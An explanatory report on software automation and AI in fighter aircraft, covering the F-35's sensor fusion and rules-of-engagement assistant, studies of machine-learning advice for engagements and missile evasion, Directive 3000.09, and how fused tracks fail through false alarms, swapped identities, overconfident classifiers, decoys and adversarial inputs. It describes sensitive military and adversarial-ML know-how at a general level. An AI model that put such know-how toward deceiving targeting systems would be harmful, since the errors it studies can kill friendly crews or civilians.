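The software in a modern fighter already takes some actions on its own, such as choosing where to point a sensor, but the pilot still decides when to fire a weapon. The table lists the main functions, starting with the most automated.

| Function | What the software does | Cost of an error | Time for the pilot to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
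| Choosing sensor modes, ranking tracks | Acts without asking | A gap in the picture, or a transmission that reveals the aircraft | Seconds or more, if the pilot notices |
| Avoiding the ground | Briefly takes over the controls | An unwanted pull-up, or a crash | Almost none |
| Releasing decoys, jamming | Follows prepared plans | Wasted decoys, or a missile hit | A few seconds |
| Identifying a track | Shows a judgement | An attack on a friend, or a missed enemy | Until the pilot fires |
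| Advising a manoeuvre or a shot | Recommends an action | A wasted missile, a worse position or a lost aircraft | Seconds to minutes |
| Firing a weapon | Carries out the pilot's command | The wrong people may die | Little or none after launch |

The software avoids the ground on its own because the pilot may have no time to act, even though a failure kills the pilot. The functions at the top are therefore not the safest ones.

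### Actions without the pilot's consent

A poor choice of sensor mode usually does little harm, because the F-35's software updates its priorities about once a second. A mistake in ranking tracks can last longer. If the software ranks a dangerous aircraft too low, the sensors measure it less often and collect less of the evidence that would correct the ranking. The pilot has time to step in but must first notice a track that the software has ranked low.

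Self-defence leaves the pilot less time. If the aircraft detects a missile 8 kilometres away, approaching at 1,000 metres per second, a pilot who takes three seconds to recognise the warning and press a button has used three of the eight seconds available. Lemons and colleagues describe pre-emptive and reactive countermeasures, which depend on the remaining decoys and on plans for particular threats, but they do not say which responses need the pilot's consent.

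An automatic response to a false alarm wastes decoys. An aircraft that carries 40 decoys and releases four at a time would have none left for a real missile after responding to ten false alarms. Pre-emptive responses also rely heavily on correct identification, because they begin before an attack. A jamming technique that works against one radar may have no effect on another.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the F-16 and F-35 have, goes further by taking over the controls. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, which can save a pilot who has become disoriented or lost consciousness in a hard turn.

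An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height every second, and it loses about another 450 metres during a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. If the software had to wait three seconds for the pilot's consent, it would have to prompt the pilot about 530 metres higher. These earlier prompts would interrupt many pilots who were diving low on purpose, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

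### The rules-of-engagement assistant

The F-35's rules-of-engagement assistant leaves the action to the pilot. The pilot first programs a rule that sets out the required evidence. Lemons and colleagues write that the software then checks each track "to determine when the sensing states and confidences have been met for declaration". Declaration here presumably means formally judging a track to be hostile.

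There is no published rule to quote here, but an invented one might require that the track has not given a valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, that two different kinds of sensor support the identification, and that the software is at least 95% confident that the track is hostile.

The right confidence threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, F the cost of shooting at a track that is not hostile, and H the cost of letting a hostile one go. Shooting has the lower expected cost when:

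(1 − p)F < pH, which is the same as p > F / (F + H)

If shooting at the wrong aircraft is 19 times as bad as letting an enemy go, the threshold for shooting is a 95% probability that the aircraft is hostile. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. How bad each mistake is varies during a mission, so a threshold that suited the plan may be wrong for a particular encounter.

A confidence threshold turns a gradual estimate into a yes or a no, so a small change in the evidence can change the answer. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the software's confidence that a track is hostile rises from 94% to 96%. The track now meets the threshold, but the odds that it is hostile have risen only from about 16 to 1 to 24 to 1. A weak new clue, one that a hostile aircraft is about 1.5 times as likely to produce as a non-hostile one, is enough to cause that rise.

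Repeated checks make a false "yes" more likely. If a harmless track has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold at each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 45% chance of crossing at least once in 30 checks. Real checks share much of the same evidence, so the increase would be smaller. Designers could require the track to stay above the threshold for several seconds, but this would add a delay. Lemons and colleagues do not say whether the F-35 does this.

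The threshold also works as intended only if the software's confidence is well calibrated. If the software reports 95% when the correct figure is 80%, one in five of those tracks is not hostile, but the pilot has accepted a risk of only one in twenty.

Meeting the rule does not in itself authorise the pilot to fire, because the actual rules of engagement may also require a commander's permission, or a hostile act that no sensor can recognise reliably. But the pilot chose the conditions in advance, so once the software reports that a track meets them, the pilot needs a reason not to fire. That reason may be hard to find on a display that has already merged the evidence. Much of the judgement is therefore made when the pilot writes the rule, before the encounter.

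### Advice on whether to attack

Researchers have also tried to build software that advises the pilot on tactics. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2021), an early example, describes a model trained to predict how well an attack would go. The team used a Brazilian Air Force simulator in which two pairs of aircraft tried to hold the same patrol point. Each aircraft carried four missiles with a range of up to 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres). The team ran 3,729 12-minute simulations containing 10,316 engagements.

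Each engagement began when an aircraft committed to an attack and ended when it turned away. The researchers scored it with an index:

index = 0.2M + 0.4R + 0.4E

M is the share of the aircraft's missiles remaining. R is close to 1 when the aircraft is within 8 kilometres of its patrol point and close to 0 beyond 12 kilometres. E is the reverse for enemy aircraft, so it is close to 1 when they are all far from the point. Experts chose the three weights, and the researchers averaged the index over the whole engagement.

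The model used 17 facts about the start of an engagement, such as the distance between the aircraft, their difference in altitude and the range of each side's weapons. It consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It explained about 80% of the variation in the index (R² = 0.80). Its typical error was 0.054, compared with about 0.12 for always guessing the average.

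That error is about as large as the effect of firing one of the four missiles, each of which is worth 0.05 on the index. So the model could distinguish a very good opportunity from a very bad one, but could not reliably rank two similar ones. Dantas and colleagues call the index a probability of success, but it is a weighted score. It also has no separate term for the loss of a friendly aircraft, which would probably matter more to a pilot than a spare missile.

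A pilot deciding whether to attack needs to compare the likely results of attacking and waiting. The model could not make this comparison because its training data covered only aircraft that had already committed to an attack. Dantas and colleagues acknowledged that the index does not show which action is better. The model also needed estimates of the enemy's weapon range and firing habits, which a pilot may not have.

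### Advice on escaping several missiles

Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), from the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, compared different actions directly in *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion*. They designed their software for remote drone operators. A long-range missile can fly for several minutes, and an operator facing more than one may lose track of some of them.

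The software evaluated eight escape manoeuvres, one for each main compass direction, all with a descent. For each manoeuvre, the team simulated 50,000 encounters between an unmanned F-16 and a single missile. They then trained a neural network to predict the miss distance, or how close the missile would come. The software needed only the missile's approximate launch position and time, not its current position.

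With several missiles, the software predicts how far each one would miss by for each direction the aircraft could take. It keeps the smallest distance for each direction, because a single hit is enough to destroy the aircraft, and recommends the direction where that distance is largest. The table shows the method with invented figures.

| Escape direction | Missile 1 misses by | Missile 2 misses by | Smaller distance |
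|---|---|---|---|
| South | 4 km | 3 km | 3 km |
| East | 6 km | 1 km | 1 km |
| North | 0 km | 7 km | 0 km |

All three directions have an average miss distance of 3.5 kilometres, but the aircraft is hit if it flies north. East is the best direction against Missile 1 alone, north is best against Missile 2 alone, and south is best against both together.

The operator sees a ring of colours around the aircraft, from green for safe directions to red for dangerous ones, and can accept more risk to continue the mission. In the researchers' example with three missiles, south was safest, but east was also fairly safe and might have kept some of the enemy aircraft in view of the radar. In another example, with four missiles launched at close range, every direction was red and one missile hit the aircraft after 34 seconds. The software could at least show that no manoeuvre in its list would work,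 which might prompt the operator to try decoys or jamming.

In a third example, six aircraft fired from farther away than the 40 to 80 kilometres in the training data, and the network was overconfident about its predictions. The targeted aircraft still escaped by following the safest direction, but nothing warned the operator that the distances were outside the training range.

The researchers also showed how the software could express uncertainty. They varied the launch data at random, ran each version through the network and looked at the spread of results. The display could then show, for example, that the miss distance would exceed 5 kilometres with 90% certainty. That percentage accounts for errors in the launch data but not in the network. It also assumes that the operator knows the missile type, and Scukins and colleagues warned that a missile better than the one assumed would make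 the predictions too optimistic. They assumed an error of only about 100 metres in the launch distance, whereas the earlier example of two F-35s 20 kilometres apart gave an error of roughly 180 metres at a range of 50 kilometres.

### From simulation to flight

Both studies tested their software in the same kind of simulation that produced the training data. More simulated fights reduce random error but do not correct a mistake in the simulator. If a real opponent's missile reached 89 kilometres instead of the simulated 74, all 10,316 engagements that Dantas and colleagues simulated would contain the same error, and their model would still score well on the ones set aside for testing.

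Opponents' behaviour is even harder to simulate accurately. In the Brazilian simulator, the aircraft switched between four scripted behaviours: patrolling, attacking, withdrawing and dodging a missile. A human opponent who learned how the software gave advice could look for situations in which its advice was poor. Researchers also have few real fights to compare with their simulations, because combat beyond visual range is rare and air forces seldom publish the data. Simulation is still an inexpensive way to reject bad ideas, since software that loses to a scripted opponent is unlikely to beat a skilled pilot.

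In the few years since these two studies, developers have put software in control of real fighters. The clearest example is Centaur, the Helsing agent that flew in the Gripen E in 2025. Helsing (2025) described its method as self-play reinforcement learning, in which software fights copies of itself and a training program adjusts it towards the decisions that led to better results. The opponent therefore improves along with the software instead of following a fixed script, but the fights still take place in a simulator.

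Saab (2025) reported three flights of a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI over the Baltic Sea, the first on 28 May. According to Felstead (2025), the aircraft handed control to Centaur, which flew complex manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. The software controlled the flying but only advised on the weapons, leaving the decision to fire to the pilot on board. The pilot could presumably also take back the controls, as a safety pilot normally can.

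Shephard Media reported in *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) that only the third flight was against a real aircraft, a Gripen D with a human pilot, and that the first two were "conducted via a simulator". This probably means the Gripen E flew against simulated opponents in those two, since Saab counted all three as flights of the aircraft.

The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data a command centre would normally supply, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). These changes made the test harder than repeating one rehearsed encounter. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project, and the team planned more flights for later that year.

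The flights showed that the agent could control a real fighter using data from its sensors. Three flights are too few to estimate reliably how often it would win. Even if all three had been identical tests, software that succeeded only 37% of the time would have had a 5% chance of succeeding in all three.

The division of work in the Gripen E also affects the decision to fire. Centaur chose the aircraft's position and then advised the pilot when to shoot. The pilot could refuse to fire, but had to judge a situation that the software had created, after taking less part in the steps that led to it.

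### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such systems is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version, which defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

The 2023 directive covers armed aircraft with crews as well as drones. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding.

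Several types of weapon are exempt from this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. So are systems that defend a crewed aircraft, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. A fighter could in principle carry a system that shoots down incoming missiles automatically without that system needing a senior review.

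A fighter whose pilot approves each target and fires each weapon also appears to be exempt, however much the software contributed to the decision. The public cannot check how officials apply the policy to particular aircraft. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any specific weapon.

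Exempt weapons must still have a display that makes clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must also test any changes they make after a weapon's initial operational testing. If the testing requirement applies to the F-35's identification software, retraining a model within minutes, as in Project Overwatch, is less useful unless testers can check the new version almost as quickly.

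On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). No new edition appears to have become public by October, so the 2023 text is the latest available. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that approval does not make them law.

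Britain, which also flies the F-35, has a similar policy. Its Ministry of Defence announced in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have human involvement appropriate to the context. Like the American directive, the policy leaves open how much a person must know or do before a weapon fires.

### The dispute over how much to delegate

Pentagon leaders argue for delegating more to AI mainly because of the speed of warfare. In April 2026, the US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The new text describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and people monitor the AI. It also says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Defense Secretary Pete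 Hegseth also cited the pace of war when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Engineers put more weight on workload. Lemons and colleagues wrote that the F-35's designers wanted to return the pilot "to the role of tactician" by automating control of the sensors. Scukins and colleagues made a similar case for software that advises pilots on missiles, since it can track six at once without overlooking one. Software could help in either way without choosing when to fire.

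AI researchers and international organisations have called for strict regulation of AI weapons, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). They worry that these weapons could behave unpredictably or operate with little human control, endangering soldiers and civilians and escalating wars. The revised targeting doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The White House said the June order would "preserve clear lines of accountability", according to Gokmen (2026) in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*.

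Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that they can judge the software's work. If a pilot fires at a friendly aircraft because the rules-of-engagement assistant reported that the track met the rules' conditions, the pilot is the easiest person to hold responsible, but the cause may be a library entry or trained model that other people supplied and the pilot could not check. Someone must therefore also be accountable for the library and the model, and for monitoring how they perform in service.

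In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on a survey of officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and some projects were at an early stage. However, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that manages education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole programme, and KJZZ did not link any of them to a fighter.

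The need for speed is also a much stronger argument for automating some functions than others. In the earlier example of a missile eight seconds away, a five-second pause would use most of the available time. In the threat-ranking example, the approaching fighter was 100 seconds from having the F-35 within weapons range, so the same pause would still leave the pilot 95 seconds. The pause could matter more if the enemy was about to fire or the pilot had several targets to deal with. Even so, an argument for releasing decoys automatically does not by itself justify letting software decide which aircraft to shoot down.

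## What can make the fused picture wrong?

The fused picture can be wrong because a sensor reports something that isn't there. Later, the software may attach a good report to the wrong track, or a classifier may misidentify the object. An opponent may also supply false evidence. Most of these errors appear on the display as ordinary symbols.

### Missile warnings without a missile

A flare can look much like a missile in images from the F-35's six fixed infrared cameras, because both are small, hot and bright. In fiscal year 2013, DOT&E reported that the system could not distinguish the two and produced a high rate of false missile warnings when a test aircraft or others in its formation released flares. In DOT&E's view, this made the warnings ineffective and reduced the pilot's situational awareness.

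A pilot who released flares to escape one missile could therefore get a false warning of another. If the software released flares automatically, each false warning could trigger more flares, which could cause more false warnings. DOT&E did not report such a loop, but designers who connect a warning system to a decoy dispenser have to rule it out.

Software can reduce these false alarms by checking how the hot spot moves. A missile on a collision course stays at nearly the same bearing and grows brighter, while a flare usually drops behind the aircraft and burns out within seconds. But if a missile is eight seconds away, a two-second check would use up a quarter of the warning time. A flare from another aircraft in the formation may also stay at a steady bearing for a while.

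DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* (fiscal year 2014) found that the cameras still had high false-alarm rates "even in later versions of software". Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force civilian who worked on the F-35A, told Breaking Defense that the missile warnings were still too sensitive, according to Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems*.

### Duplicate, merged and swapped tracks

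A genuine report can still fail to join the right track. Suppose the F-35 is tracking an aircraft that flies at 250 metres per second, and another fighter's report on it arrives two seconds late without a usable time stamp, so it places the aircraft 500 metres behind its true position. If the track and the report each have an error of 100 metres, the association distance d² is 500² / (100² + 100²), or 12.5. This exceeds the limit of 9 in the earlier example, so the software starts a second track. The pilot sees two aircraft, one behind the other, and may set aside a missile for each.

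Software can remove duplicate tracks by merging those that have moved together for some time. However, two aircraft in close formation also move together, so the software can mistakenly merge them into one track.

Radar can also detect two aircraft as one. For example, a radar beam 3 degrees wide is about 2.6 kilometres across at a range of 50 kilometres. Two fighters side by side within the beam, at the same distance and speed, may return a single echo, leading the pilot to prepare for only one opponent. An infrared camera with finer angular resolution could separate them in clear air but probably not through thick cloud.

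A swapped identity is harder to notice. If a friendly and an enemy aircraft pass close to each other, the next reports may fit either track, and the software may assign each aircraft's reports to the other's track. The green and red symbols then continue smoothly across the display, each over the wrong aircraft.

Suppose that before the crossing the software was 98% sure that one aircraft was a friend and 95% sure that the other was hostile, and that these are the only two possibilities. If there is a 30% chance that the tracks have swapped, the probability that the green symbol still marks a friend is:

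0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.70

The same calculation gives a 67% probability that the red symbol marks an enemy. Software that carries identities forward unchanged would keep showing 98% and 95%. The red track would still satisfy a rule of engagement that required 95% confidence, even though the aircraft would be a friend about one time in three.

The cautious response is to downgrade both tracks until new evidence arrives. An IFF query can quickly identify the friend if it replies. If neither aircraft replies, the software needs other evidence, such as a signal from the enemy's radar, which the enemy may keep off. The software can also keep both explanations open, but each ambiguous crossing doubles their number. After ten crossings there would be 1,024, so the software has to discard the least likely ones, and it will occasionally discard the right one.

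Mitchell and Schuck's measures of correctness and continuity would reveal these errors in a test. Correctness means that all the data from one real object go to one track, and continuity means that the track keeps its associations for as long as a sensor can observe the object. Calculating either requires knowing where each aircraft really was, which testers can know on an instrumented test range but a pilot in combat cannot.

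### What testers found in the F-35's tracks

In fiscal year 2013, DOT&E reported that poor-quality tracks from the F-35's radar or fusion had prevented targeting solutions (the data a weapon needs to reach its target) in simulated engagements. By early December 2013, the test team had completed only four of the eight live weapons tests due by then. Inadequate radar, fusion and infrared targeting blocked the next tests, and DOT&E expected a delay of four to six months.

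A year later, DOT&E still called fusion deficient, both for the aircraft's own sensors and for data from outside, and found that the six infrared cameras were producing false tracks. It did not say how many of these were duplicates of real aircraft and how many corresponded to nothing real. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by POGO, an American watchdog group critical of the programme, described pilots who turned off some of the inputs because of false targets, unstable images and too much information. That would reduce clutter on the display, but it could also remove the evidence needed to correct a track.

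The public record of what engineers later fixed is incomplete. DOT&E reported that a software version that began flight tests in June 2014 was more stable. That month, officials reviewed nearly 1,500 deficiency reports on Block 2B, the first F-35 software meant for combat, and found that 1,151 still needed work. The reports covered all of the software, not only fusion, and the programme postponed some fixes to later versions. In fiscal year 2015, DOT&E wrote that the programme was still discovering deficiencies faster than it corrected them. By then, Block 2B had reached operational squadrons, and its problems in fusion and electronic warfare meant that pilots needed outside help to avoid threats.

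The developers' later work on display clutter may have helped, but nobody appears to have published rates of false tracks or false missile warnings from before and after it, so outsiders cannot tell how much either improved. The findings are also too old to describe today's F-35. Its newer TR-3 computers have had software problems too, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

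The E-3, a large surveillance aircraft with a powerful radar, has had similar trouble despite carrying a team of operators. In tests in fiscal year 2016, it had "difficulty in combining various on- and off-board sensor data" consistently into a single track, according to Inside Defense.

### When sensors fail together

Adding a sensor protects against a fault only if the new sensor does not share it. Suppose each of two sensors gives a wrong reading on one flight in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both sensors will be wrong on the same flight about once in a million flights. If 5% of each sensor's faults have a cause that affects both sensors, both will be wrong about once in 20,000 flights, or about 50 times as often.

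Navigation is one such common factor, because the software uses the aircraft's own position and heading to place every sensor's measurements on the map. If the heading is wrong by half a degree, an object 50 kilometres away appears about 440 metres to one side of its true position. The error is the same for every sensor on board, so their measurements still agree and d² stays small. The pilot may notice a problem only when tracks from other aircraft don't line up with the aircraft's own and appear as duplicates.

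In 2013, DOT&E found that when the F-35 was not receiving GPS updates, its estimates of its own position and velocity had errors large enough to prevent accurate targeting. The programme also suspended its weapons accuracy tests in August 2014 after discovering a navigation fault. Testers confirmed in October that the fault had been corrected, and the tests resumed in November.

Software can detect a heading error by comparing one aircraft's tracks with another's tracks of the same objects and looking for a consistent offset. It must first match some objects correctly, and the other aircraft's navigation must be accurate. Jamming that blocks GPS for a whole formation could make the comparison unreliable when the pilots need it.

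The loss of an F-35A at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022 shows how one disturbance can affect several sensors at once. It was a flight-control accident and did not involve the fusion engine or any target track, but the flight-control software also had to combine readings from several sensors and decide which to exclude.

The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) reconstructs the last few seconds. The aircraft was the third of four to land and was 3,000 to 4,000 feet (roughly 900 to 1,200 metres) behind the one in front, although local rules required 9,000 feet in that evening's light wind. For three seconds it flew through wake turbulence, the spinning air that another aircraft leaves behind.

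The F-35 measures the air around it with a probe and a flush pressure port on each side. The turbulence disturbed all four sensors at once. The software excluded the left probe and warned the pilot that the air data had degraded. The right probe's readings then repeatedly went outside the permitted limits and came back, and each time the software switched between its primary and backup sources.

At every switch, the software added a correction to keep the controls from moving abruptly. Each correction normally faded over four seconds, but the switches came so quickly that the corrections added up. For example, if each correction started at 10 degrees and faded steadily over the four seconds, five switches half a second apart would cause an error of 37.5 degrees.

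In the accident, the software's estimate of the aircraft's angle to the airflow was eventually off by more than 40 degrees. The software moved the control surfaces based on this estimate, and the aircraft stopped responding properly to the pilot. The pilot ejected about seven seconds after the warning and had minor injuries. Air Combat Command's *ACC Releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-35A Crash in Utah* (2023) valued the aircraft at about $166.3 million.

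The investigators found that the sensors and the flight-control system had worked as designed. They attributed the crash to errors in the air data system and named the pilot's failure to leave more space as a significant contributing factor. When they reproduced the sensor exclusions in a simulator, the simulated aircraft went out of control every time, even though the simulator could not reproduce the turbulence.

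F-35s had flown more than 600,000 hours without a known case of wake turbulence affecting the air data system in this way. The matching sensors on the left and right protected the aircraft against a broken probe, but not against turbulence that affected both sides. A fusion engine that switches repeatedly between sources could have a similar weakness if its designers assumed that switches would be rare. There is no public evidence that the F-35's fusion engine has this weakness.

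### Unfamiliar targets and misplaced confidence

A system can track an object accurately and still misidentify it. A classifier without an "unknown" option will label a new aircraft, or a radar mode that an enemy has reserved for wartime, as a familiar one. Misidentification can be fatal. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts a fatal case from 2003, when an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile.

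A classifier can also fail on types it was trained to recognize if they look different from the training examples. This difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. A well-known example is a 2021 US Air Force test. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* in December 2021, reported a description of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer.

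The experimental program performed well on data from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor that was searching for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but gave its answers a confidence rating of 90%. He blamed the training data.

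If the program reported 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, a user would expect about 10 errors and get about 75. Simpson's account omits the number of images and possible answers. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result does not show which change reduced accuracy. The test used ground targets and a program that is now about five years old, so its 25% accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

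Overconfidence outside the training data has not gone away, however, as the 2024 missile-evasion study by Scukins and colleagues showed.

Fusion can carry one source's overconfidence into the combined result. Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or not, and a classifier reports a 90% probability that it is hostile, or odds of 9 to 1. Another sensor provides well-measured evidence that would by itself make the probability 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4, or 69%. If the classifier's answers are worthless in these conditions, the correct figure is 20%, but the pilot sees the track presented as probably hostile.

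### Correcting the confidence and rejecting unknowns

Engineers can reduce overconfidence with a simple method called temperature scaling. They divide the classifier's raw scores by a number, T, before converting them to percentages. In an earlier example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 became 84%, 11% and 4%. With T set to 2, they become 63%, 23% and 14%. The ranking stays the same, so the classifier still makes the same mistakes, but with lower confidence.

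Engineers choose T by comparing the program's confidence with its accuracy on labelled examples. If those examples all come from the familiar sensor and viewing angle, T will suit those conditions but may be far too small for new ones. In the 2021 test, temperature scaling on the original data would probably have done little to reduce the overconfidence, because the program performed well on those data.

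Another method, conformal prediction, produces a list of possible types instead of a single answer. Engineers set aside, say, 1,000 labelled signals not used in training. They find a score limit that would put the correct type on the list for at least 90% of them. For a new signal, the software lists every type that passes the limit. The list may contain one type, several or none. An empty list suggests that the signal is unfamiliar.

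Conformal prediction mathematically guarantees that the list will contain the right type about 90% of the time, but only if new signals come from the same mix of conditions as the 1,000 earlier signals. The guarantee no longer applies if an opponent changes the signals. The 90% is also an average over all signals, so the method could do much worse on one rare and dangerous radar. And a list of four types may reflect the uncertainty accurately without helping a pilot who has seconds to decide.

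Designers can also add a separate test that rejects signals too different from the training data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 signals come from unknown emitters, and the test rejects 80% of the unknown signals and 5% of the known ones. It will reject 65 signals, only 16 of them unknown, and the classifier will misidentify the other four unknown signals. A stricter test would catch some of those four but reject more signals that the classifier could have named correctly.

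In a 2026 study, Bhutia and colleagues similarly left some belief unassigned and allowed answers such as "bomber or airliner". They tested their method only on aircraft types in the training data, so their results do not show how well it would reject a new type.

More varied training data would address the cause. Defense One cited Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, who explained that a model becomes brittle when too many of its examples come from one type of sensor or one viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but militaries cannot expect an opponent to let them photograph its missile launchers. Militaries often have plenty of overhead images but few from other angles, so they increasingly use synthetic images, which may leave out the features that would matter in a war.

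In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, the officer in charge of the service's planned battle network, argued for limiting AI models to narrow uses in which people still have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. Checking is easier for an analyst studying an image at a desk than for a pilot judging a radar signal from an aircraft beyond visual range.

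### Deception

An opponent can cause these errors on purpose, most simply by keeping radars silent to withhold evidence. Decoys create false evidence. A flare imitates the heat of an engine, and other decoys imitate an aircraft's radar echo. Electronic systems can send a radar false echoes or copy the signals of another emitter. The pilot may see aircraft that don't exist, a real aircraft in the wrong place, or a missile site where there is only a transmitter.

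The F-35's trouble with flares in 2013 shows that a decoy can mislead a sensor it was never meant to fool.

Software can check whether a suspicious object behaves like a real aircraft. A false echo may appear to turn impossibly fast or give off no heat. But a good decoy flies like an aircraft, and at long range the infrared camera may not detect a real aircraft's heat either. If the software treats a lack of detected heat as proof of a decoy, it will sometimes discard a real threat.

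Trained classifiers can also be vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. Much of the published evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter an image file before the classifier processes it. They have shown since about 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. But these researchers controlled the exact numbers that entered the model, and many also had a copy of the model, while an enemy aircraft has neither advantage.

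Researchers have also fooled image classifiers by placing a specially made object or printed pattern in front of a real sensor, often at short range and with civilian subjects such as road signs. Physical patterns are harder to make because they have to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The experiments show that the weakness can exist outside a computer, but not that anyone has fooled a classifier on a fighter. An air force that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

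Developers can train a classifier on misleading examples to help it resist them. This works best against the kinds of deception they anticipated, and it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Realistic tests are also hard to arrange. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for sustained investment in test facilities that can imitate threats, including those based on AI and new electronic-warfare technology. Until those facilities exist, even the government may have limited evidence of how well its aircraft resist such threats.

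### How a merged symbol hides the conflict

A merged symbol can hide an error from any of these stages, and the track's stated error may not reveal it. Suppose the radar measures an aircraft's distance as 40,000 metres and a datalink report gives 40,350 metres, each with a stated error of 100 metres. The association distance d² is 350² / (100² + 100²), or about 6.1, which is below the limit of 9, so the software combines them. The textbook rule puts the aircraft at 40,175 metres with a stated error of only 71 metres.

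Ordinary errors would produce a gap this large only about once in 75 cases, so it is more likely than usual that one source is wrong or that there are two aircraft. The stated error is still the same as if the sources had agreed, although an estimate that included the gap would have an error of about 200 metres. The pilot sees one symbol in a place that neither source reported, and is not shown the gap or the larger error.

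When sources disagree, designers could have the software increase the track's stated error, or mark the track so that the pilot can call up the separate readings. Neither would reveal a shared navigation error, which leaves the sources in agreement. The software would also need a threshold for how much disagreement to mark, and that threshold would miss some real conflicts and raise some false alarms. If marks appeared too often, they would bring back some of the clutter that fusion was meant to remove.

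### When several sensors are harder to fool

The usual reply to these concerns is that an opponent has to fool several sensors at once. Mitchell and Schuck support this by comparing three sources. IFF depends on the target's cooperation, an electronic warfare system depends on signals the target sends for its own purposes, and radar needs no cooperation. The three have different error patterns, so an error in one is less likely to appear in another.

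How much this helps depends on how the software combines the evidence. Suppose a decoy has a 50% chance of passing for an aircraft on radar, 20% in the infrared and 10% on the electronic warfare system. For a real aircraft, the chances of registering are 90%, 70% and 50%. The table assumes that the three sensors' results are independent.

| Evidence the software requires | Accepts the decoy | Accepts the real aircraft |
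|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 64% | 98.5% |
| At least two sensors | 15% | 80% |
| All three sensors | 1% | 31.5% |

If any one sensor is enough to confirm an aircraft, adding sensors makes the system easier to fool, because the decoy has to fool only one of them. If all three must agree, the decoy almost never succeeds, but the software misses more than two-thirds of real aircraft. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise with these numbers. A real fusion engine would weigh the strength of each reading instead of counting sensors, but the same trade-off would apply.

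The assumption that the sensors are fooled independently matters just as much. If an opponent builds a decoy that fools all three sensors at once half the time, its chance of passing the strictest rule rises from 1% to 50%. Such a decoy would be harder to build, since it would need to produce the right echo, heat and radio signals in the same place at the same time. But researchers studying driverless cars have made physical objects that mislead a camera and a laser scanner together.

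Having several sensors also helps only if they can all observe the object. In Frey's example of 35 aircraft, at least seven appeared only as infrared directions. To mislead the F-35 about one of those seven, an opponent would at first have to fool only one onboard sensor.

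## How do people respond when the machine is wrong?

The pilot may be the only person who can catch an error in the fused picture before a weapon leaves the aircraft. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a false output, such as firing at a friendly aircraft that the software has marked as hostile. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it, such as a missile launch that triggers no warning.

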